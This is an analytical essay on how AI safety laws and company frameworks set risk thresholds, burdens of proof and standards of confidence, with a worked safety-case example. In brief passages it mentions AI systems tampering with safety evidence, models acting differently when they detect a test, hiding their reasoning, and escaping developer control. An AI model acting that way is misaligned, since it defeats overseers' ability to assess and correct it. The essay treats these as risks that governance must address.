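The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient who takes a risky drug stands to gain from it and can usually refuse it, while the people killed in an AI catastrophe may never have used the model or received any of its $20 billion in benefits. Adding everyone's gains and losses together hides this difference, and the July bill's definition does not require anyone to consider who bears the risk.

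The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can stop improving its safeguards early. Suppose Hazel could spend $1 billion to cut its risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, reducing the expected loss by $9 billion. The British principle "as low as reasonably practicable" would require Hazel to spend the money, but the benefits test would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A developer can often release a safer model three months later instead, so it may be fairer to compare releasing now with waiting, rather than with never releasing.

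Then there is the question of confidence. Nobody would know Hazel's risk as exactly as the table suggests. Say the verifier is 90% sure that the risk is 1 in 1,000 but sees a 10% chance that the safeguards have a serious flaw, in which case it is 1 in 20. The average risk is:

0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.59%

At $1 trillion per catastrophe, the expected loss is $5.9 billion, and the model passes easily. If the rule required 95% confidence that the benefits outweigh the risk, the model would fail, because there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 20, above the break-even point of 1 in 50. The definition doesn't specify a confidence level, so a verifier could defend either method.

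Benefits are uncertain too, and the developer usually knows most about them. A company that expects its model to speed up drug discovery can claim a very large benefit, and the verifier will struggle to disprove the estimate before release. This may be the more serious practical problem with the test, because an optimistic forecast of benefits raises the amount of risk the developer is allowed to impose.

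### When the government must show imminent danger

The July bill also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This separate test did not include the model's usefulness.

The bill defined imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the listed harms. Under a literal reading, the risk must be imminent, but the harm itself could be years off. A model already in use that could foreseeably help someone make a pathogen next year arguably poses a present risk. Many judges would probably give "imminent" more of its ordinary meaning, which suggests a very high bar, such as an attack that is days away, since otherwise the word would add little. The sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*,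 repeats the definition without resolving the ambiguity. The bill does not attach a probability to either "material" or "imminent".

The government bore the burden of proof, but the bill made that burden fairly light. The procedure went as follows:

1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too pressing.
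2. The developer had 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary had 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing the Secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".
3. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model restricted, the Secretary had to issue a final order with written reasons. That would last 90 days, and each renewal needed a fresh finding.
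4. A federal court could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Apart from constitutional claims, the developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one existed.

"Adequate evidence" is probably a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. The bill left the phrase undefined, but US federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information for a reasonable belief, and officials can suspend a contractor on that basis while they investigate. The bill required "clear and convincing evidence" from anyone suing a verifier, which suggests that the weaker wording was deliberate.

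The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer, and the court would check whether the decision was reasonable, without deciding for itself whether the model was dangerous. A Secretary with a plausible case could therefore have kept a model off the market for months. Each day of violation could cost a company $10 million, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

So the government might have been able to act on much less than near-certainty. A developer could fairly complain that an official with a grudge might use this power on weak evidence, and that a rival might release a model during the month and a half that the developer's own was off the market. The counterargument is that an emergency power is useless if officials need conclusive proof of a catastrophe before it happens.

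### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic has proposed both a looser test and a stricter one. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026, makes recommendations mainly to the US government. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. The framework also sets out "possible approaches" to blocking unsafe models. Under one, a government agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place.

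"Significant" has no numerical threshold, and the danger need not be imminent. The agency could also act if the developer had not completed its assessments or had given the evaluator too little time or access. This puts a duty on the developer to produce evidence, so a company could not keep its model on the market by failing to look for problems.

The framework also suggests restraining the agency by requiring it to go to court for every remedy, or by letting it act only on the findings of the assessment or evaluator, not on its own view of the risk. The second restraint would make the evaluator's judgement decisive. Anthropic recognised that companies might go "evaluator shopping" for a lenient reviewer, and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

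In October the news site Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those same thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

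Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to stop the company, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

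Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments two years earlier and now works for the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. This is a strong criticism, because a judge who weighs a company's lost revenue but is not told to weigh the disaster that the order might prevent will probably lean towards release before looking at the evidence. The lost revenue is also certain and easy to count. A judge might still consider the danger, since it is the reason for the petition.

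Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden state frontier AI laws, and Hashim thinks it might have left the authorities with less power to stop a dangerous model than they already had.

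The draft bill only partly matched the June framework, although an Anthropic spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in" that document. The draft relied on court enforcement, which was one of the framework's options, but it required the risk to be imminent, whereas the framework would have let an agency act on a finding of "significant" risk. Under the draft, the court was not to defer to an independent evaluator, to whom the framework gave great weight. The framework also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal regime, and critics of the draft did not consider it rigorous.

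Anthropic had a reason to want independent judges. Hashim describes it as a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and a court that decides for itself protects much better against a politically motivated order than the July FRONTIER Act did. But a reckless developer with a dangerous model would get the same protection. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

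In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training as well as release. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule is unusual because it would apply without anyone having to prove anything. The wait would give people time to collect evidence, but a developer could go ahead afterward even if it still knew little.

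### Approval and government standards

Other proposals would make the developer satisfy the government first. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would bring back the approach of the final SB 1047 at the federal level. Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups demanded more in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The coalition wrote that the government, "not AI companies", must set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", but did not say how strict the standards should be.

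Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would create a licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues report that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and that independent organisations would do the verification. In their view, the bill would formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

A requirement for approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, so officials can refuse a model whose risk nobody can estimate. The system's strictness also depends on what officials must find before approving a model. Hazel's model would pass a test of whether its benefits outweigh its risks, but it would fail a fixed risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

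The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would require AI models to meet safety standards written by the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. In the same announcement, Jacobs described a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

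The draft would leave much of the detail to officials. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, could even require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Like Amodei's waiting period, such a limit needs no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Officials can update standards as testing improves, which Congress would do slowly if at all, but they could also write weak ones. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

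The most restrictive proposal came from outside Congress. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a model bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems are used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous ones. No amount of evidence would allow a banned system to be released, so the dispute would be over which systems to ban rather than how much confidence in their safety to require.

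### The 3,000 failed attempts under each rule

The developer whose expert testers failed 3,000 times to get help with a biological weapon would be in a very different position under each of these rules.

In California, the developer would publish a summary of its risk assessment and could then release the model without the result having to meet any threshold. Under the European code, the developer would have to decide whether 3,000 failures put the biological risk in an acceptable tier, with a margin for attackers more patient or inventive than its testers. It would use its own criteria, but the AI Office could ask why the margin was no wider.

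Under the benefits test, the more useful a model is, the weaker the evidence its developer needs. A model as valuable as Hazel's needs a risk below 1 in 50, and 3,000 failures by capable testers would do much to persuade a verifier of that, at least for biological weapons. For a model a thousandth as valuable, the risk would have to be below 1 in 50,000, and the same test would provide far too little evidence.

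The developer would cite the 3,000 failures at the hearing, making it harder for a Commerce Secretary to show imminent danger. But the developer might have done nearly as well without testing, since the Secretary would then have no test results to use as evidence. An imminence test that puts the burden of proof on the government can therefore reward developers for not testing, unless the law also requires them to test. The July FRONTIER Act dealt with this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, but only for the largest frontier developers.

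If the developer needs approval before release, officials who doubted the result could ask for another 3,000 attempts by different biologists. The model would stay unreleased during those attempts, so the developer would have a strong incentive to help the biologists finish quickly.

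## Developers' commitments and the meaning of high confidence

Until Congress passes one of these bills, an American developer mostly decides for itself whether a model may proceed, under a safety framework that it wrote and can change. The decision often depends on one or two words in that framework, such as "strong", "sufficiently" or "acceptable".

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised to develop or deploy a model further only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all.

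The promise not to proceed was unconditional, but each company would choose its own thresholds and do its own assessment. The commitments also set no required level of confidence, so a company could claim to have kept the promise whether it thought its model was probably below the threshold or was almost certain of it.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks. The thresholds in these frameworks are mostly levels of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold determines when a developer must add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards or how sure the developer must be that the safeguards work.

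### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its main standard is a "strong argument". If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model.

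The developer whose expert testers failed 3,000 times to get help with such a weapon would have good evidence for half of this argument but none for the other half. Someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards that the testers failed to beat.

The policy is more demanding about models that could automate AI research. Once such models exist, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and might be able to tamper with it. Anthropic therefore wants "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful look at whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

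But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it expects to meet some of them anyway. For its own models, it firmly promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. This resembles the benefits test in the July FRONTIER Act, except that the developer itself weighs the benefits against the risks.

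Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report too.

Anthropic must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must delay until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions. If one competitor is close behind and careless, neither duty applies, although Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider a pause.

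Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is looser than the earlier policy. The 2025 version described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The rewrite made that commitment conditional on competitors. One commenter in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong called the change "massive" because the old text had read as an unconditional promise.

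Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. That could well be true, but any company in a race can make the same argument, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it applies.

Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported trouble with the old standard. In February it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

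Although the policy is now looser about when to stop, it has become stricter about disclosure. Anthropic publishes more than before, and since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

In May 2026, OpenAI still described its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 as the foundation of its approach. The company promises not to deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, far above the Californian threshold.

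An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone they appoint then decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of AI companies' safety policies, called the proposed safeguards against misuse reasonable but said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The critic's point is that a developer can list good safeguards without committing to how well they must work.

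Under the 2025 version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging any change, but a rival's behaviour can still affect what counts as sufficient.

In 2026, OpenAI's practice became stricter than its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that August, disclosed a security incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. The company had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, remained on hold until the company had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended.

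OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

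One of the August rules is unusually precise. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine "conclusively" that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like "sufficiently", "conclusively" is a verbal standard, but this rule also sets a deadline and makes pausing the default.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that passing each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

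The word "demonstrating" puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since requiring developers to show something before they proceed is stricter than letting them proceed without showing anything. Still, the requirement is a limit only if someone other than the developer can find the demonstration insufficient.

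OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity measures a model's capability, so two models with the same score could have very different safeguards, and a developer could be far more confident in one set than in the other.

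### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says its process ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google can deploy a model widely.

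Google must now judge whether risk is acceptable in more situations, though it still makes that judgement itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the previous version of its framework extended safety case reviews from public releases to large internal ones, once a model had reached certain critical levels. Version 3.1 added an earlier set of "tracked" levels and, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, a tougher security standard for three kinds of capability. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both additions but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

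Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, used a comparative test. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes listed in the framework if the company could not reduce the risk. It could keep developing a model that gave significant help but was not enough on its own, but would not release that model until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

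The word "uniquely" matters because if attackers could cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, however dangerous it is. This reasoning makes sense for one model at a time, because withholding that model might prevent nothing. If every company reasons this way, though, none has to stop, because each can point to the others.

### Why xAI's test rates are not probabilities of catastrophe

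xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used actual numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

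Anyone with the test and the model can check whether xAI has met these criteria, which isn't true of a "strong argument". The criteria are also lenient. If xAI scored the 3,000 expert attempts in the same way, the model would pass even if 149 of them succeeded. On MASK, a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

The 1 in 20 rate in the first criterion is a share of test questions, so the criterion does not accept a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that, over some period, at least one of the model's users gets useful help, builds a weapon and kills many people with it. To estimate that probability from the test rate, a developer would need to know how many people will try, how often each will try, whether the answers are correct, and how many attackers could carry out the rest of the plan.

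The rate could make the danger look too small. Suppose an attacker rewords a question repeatedly and each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success. The chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one success is above 50% after 14 attempts and 99.4% after 100. But the attempts may not be independent. If the model always answers the same 5% of questions and refuses the rest, rewording might never help.

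But the rate could also overstate the danger, because someone who gets a prohibited answer still has much to do before they have a weapon. A model with a 4% answer rate could pose a tiny yearly risk of catastrophe if few people want to misuse it and even fewer are able to, while a model with the same rate and more biological knowledge could be very dangerous.

The dishonesty rate is an even poorer measure of the probability of harm, because a model that often lies about trivial things might be less dangerous than one that rarely lies but lies about its own safety tests.

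Anthropic instead uses numbers to define when a duty begins. A model crosses the company's threshold for automated research if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If the usual yearly gain were ninefold, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the standard for safety is again a strong argument, without a number.

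### Scientists' calls for confidence and consensus

AI researchers outside the companies have often asked for more, though they too have usually stated their standards in words rather than numbers. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the letter, developers should build powerful AI only "once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. That confidence should be well justified and "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

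Under this standard, the required confidence rises with the potential harm, which is true of few company frameworks. A developer might need to be fairly sure that a model is safe if it could cause $1 billion of damage, and far surer if it could kill millions. The letter also asked for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law, where the prosecution must meet that standard to prove guilt. The letter applied it to safety, in effect presuming that systems are dangerous until proven otherwise.

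Leading Chinese and Western scientists made a more exact demand in September 2024, at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called on developers of sufficiently capable systems to submit a "high-confidence safety case", which they defined as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe.

The Venice statement called for numbers but left it to the scientists whom the developer had to convince to decide which numbers would be good enough. It also warned that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model and can't by itself guarantee the safety of an advanced one. On that view, the 3,000 failed attempts would be a small part of the developer's case, and most of it would have to concern how the system works.

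In October 2025, another statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support.

Consensus means that most people in a group agree, while confidence in an argument depends on how well the evidence supports its conclusion. Broad consensus can exist without high confidence. For example, 95 out of 100 experts could agree that a system is probably safe while each of them sees a 10% chance of disaster. The superintelligence statement calls for agreement that development *will* be safe, which is stronger than "probably", but it doesn't specify how sure each scientist must be.

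Agreement may also add less evidence than it seems to. If the 95 experts rely on the same flawed test, they will all be wrong. A smaller group that examined the system in different ways might deserve more trust.

A sound argument may fail to produce consensus. Experts may lack access to confidential details, work for a competitor, or not have had time to check the argument. A consensus rule lets such people block a safe system for years. Supporters of the statement would probably accept such delays, since they think a mistake could be irreversible.

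Asking for consensus still makes practical sense, because legislators and the public can't follow a 200-page technical argument but can find out whether independent scientists accept it. A developer can also write a persuasive argument for its own product much more easily than it can persuade most of a scientific field. The Venice standard requires both a specific analysis and a scientific community that finds it convincing. That seems better than either alone, although someone would still have to decide which scientists to ask and how many may disagree.

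### Confidence and likelihood

Definitions of "high confidence" from other fields may help clarify what would make a safety case "high-confidence." Climate scientists and intelligence analysts, who regularly advise governments on uncertain dangers, have had to define the phrase, and both groups separate confidence from likelihood.

Likelihood is how probable an event is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "confidence" to describe the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. The panel grades confidence from "very low" to "very high" and warns readers not to interpret these grades as probabilities. US intelligence agencies make a similar distinction. Under their directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

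Two people can give the same likelihood with different levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that its chance of landing heads is 50%. Someone who has never seen a particular bent coin might also guess 50%, but with low confidence. Ten more tosses could change the second person's estimate but would hardly affect the first person's.

A "high-confidence safety case" can mean strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. But a developer could also have high confidence, in the IPCC's sense, in an assessment that its AI model is quite likely to help terrorists, so "we have high confidence in our assessment" does not necessarily mean that the model is safe.

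Both groups also attach numbers to their words for likelihood, and the numbers differ:

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale but not on the IPCC's. Neither scale is much use for describing the risk of catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, and the agencies' lowest covers 1 to 5%. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times smaller than a risk of 1 in 100, but a developer that used these scales would have no word to distinguish them.

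### How people read such words

Without a scale, readers decide for themselves what probability a phrase means. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered this after a 1951 estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

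Psychologists have since tested this on larger groups. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside the word in the sentence. The volunteers tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table. A later version of the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages found the same tendency, and that printing the range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

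People also differ widely in the probabilities they attach to the same phrase. In a survey by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018), about 1,700 people assigned percentages to 23 common words and phrases. For "real possibility", 90% of the answers fell between about 20% and 80%, a range similar to that given by Kent's colleagues nearly seventy years earlier.

These figures mostly concern ordinary readers and everyday or climate events, so they may not carry over exactly to experts who assess AI. But AI developers do use such words for their most important conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says in one heading that it is "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals affecting most of their behaviour) that nobody has noticed. It says in another that it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from such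 a model.

Two readers who relied on these words alone could reach very different results:

- One takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 80%. The chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%.
- The other takes them as 10% and 55%. The chance is 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%.

The second figure is more than twenty times the first, and both readings are reasonable. Either would overstate the chance of catastrophe if some misaligned models never attempted anything catastrophic. Changes in verbal ratings are just as hard to interpret. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Readers learn that the risk went up, which is useful, but not whether it doubled or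 grew a hundredfold.

### Judgement against a test of breach

Developers still have a reasonable case for expressing confidence in words rather than numbers. Tests for dangerous capabilities change quickly, so a number attached to this year's test may mean little next year. Anthropic found its fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make. A verbal standard also lets decision-makers respond to unforeseen evidence. If a model passed every test but began to hide its reasoning, they could decide that the argument for safety was no longer strong. A company with only xAI's two rates could still deploy the model.

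Numbers can also suggest precision that doesn't exist. A team that must report a probability below 1 in 10,000 will probably find a way to produce one. Saying "we don't have a strong argument" may be more honest than making up a figure, and managers may find it harder to ignore.

The main objection is that nobody can show that a company has broken a standard like "strong" or "sufficient". By contrast, Anthropic could identify two lapses under an earlier policy, and outsiders could understand them, because that policy contained numbers. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required.

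Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement. It had sensible reasons, since the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and nobody knew how to measure the buffer reliably. But the changes would make a future lapse harder to detect. An argument that is slightly too weak is less obvious than a missed deadline, and the people who would have to notice the weakness are usually the ones who accepted the argument.

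Vague wording also allows a standard to weaken without any change in the text. Under pressure from a competitor's release, a committee may accept as "sufficient" in December what it would have rejected in June, perhaps without noticing the change. In the essay that also proposed legislation, Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A verbal standard that a developer applies to itself depends mostly on the developer's willingness to do so.

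Independent judgment is an alternative to setting a number. Criminal courts generally apply "beyond a reasonable doubt" without a percentage, largely because a jury, rather than the prosecutor, decides whether the case meets that standard, and its acquittal is final. Anthropic has adopted part of this idea in its policy, which requires outside reviewers for heavily redacted reports on its most capable models. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they are free to publish their disagreements. However, they have no veto, and Anthropic may receive their comments after its executives have already approved the report.

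## Measuring confidence in a safety case

An outside reviewer can use methods from safety engineering to find the weak steps in a developer's safety case and to rate how much confidence the whole case deserves, sometimes as a number. Safety engineers were arguing about those numbers long before anyone applied them to frontier AI.

### Where doubt enters

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The claim that the decision depends on goes at the top. Arguments break it down into narrower claims, and evidence supports the narrowest ones. The developer whose expert testers failed 3,000 times to get help with a biological weapon might start with this:

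- Top claim: Releasing the model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon.
- Sub-claim A: Users cannot get such help past the model's safeguards. The evidence is the 3,000 failed attempts.
- Sub-claim B: Nobody will steal the model and remove its safeguards. The evidence is that a security firm spent a month trying to break in and failed.

A and B establish the top claim only on the assumption that there is no other way to misuse the model. For example, an employee with access to an unprotected copy could misuse it without stealing it or beating the safeguards. Engineers write such an assumption into the case as a "side-claim", so that someone has to defend it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, say that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

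Sub-claim A also goes well beyond its evidence, so it needs an argument to connect the two. Authors sometimes omit that argument. Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks gives evidence, but no argument, for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel attacks.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. Sub-claim A has at least two:

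- The testers may be less skilled than real attackers.
- The model may behave differently when tested. If it recognises a test and refuses more firmly than it would with an ordinary user, the results are a poor record of its normal behaviour.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters by what they call into question. The doubt about skill undermines the link between evidence and claim, while the doubt about test behaviour undermines the evidence itself. A defeater can also contradict the claim directly. If a user posted a working trick online, sub-claim A would be false even if another 3,000 attempts failed.

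### Multiplying confidence and adding up doubts

The simplest way to score a safety case is to give each claim a probability and multiply. A reviewer who is 95% sure of A and 95% sure of B would be about 90% sure of both. With five sub-claims at 95% each, the result is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%

This calculation assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is false wouldn't change anyone's confidence in the others. That is often untrue. If the same overworked team checked all five, a week of careless work could lead to errors in several of them.

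A more cautious method, the "sum of doubts", adds the doubts together. Five doubts of 5% make 25%, so confidence in the whole is at least 75%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the lower bound holds however the claims are related, because confidence is lowest when the doubts never overlap. If the five claims were always true or false together, confidence would be 95%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

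Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claimed it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It allowed one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Even this short argument needed seven probabilities. With illustrative figures, multiplying the probabilities gave 20% confidence, and adding up the doubts gave zero.

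To reach 95% overall, the developer would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven. One of them concerned whether executives would switch off a commercial product within a day, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure of this in advance.

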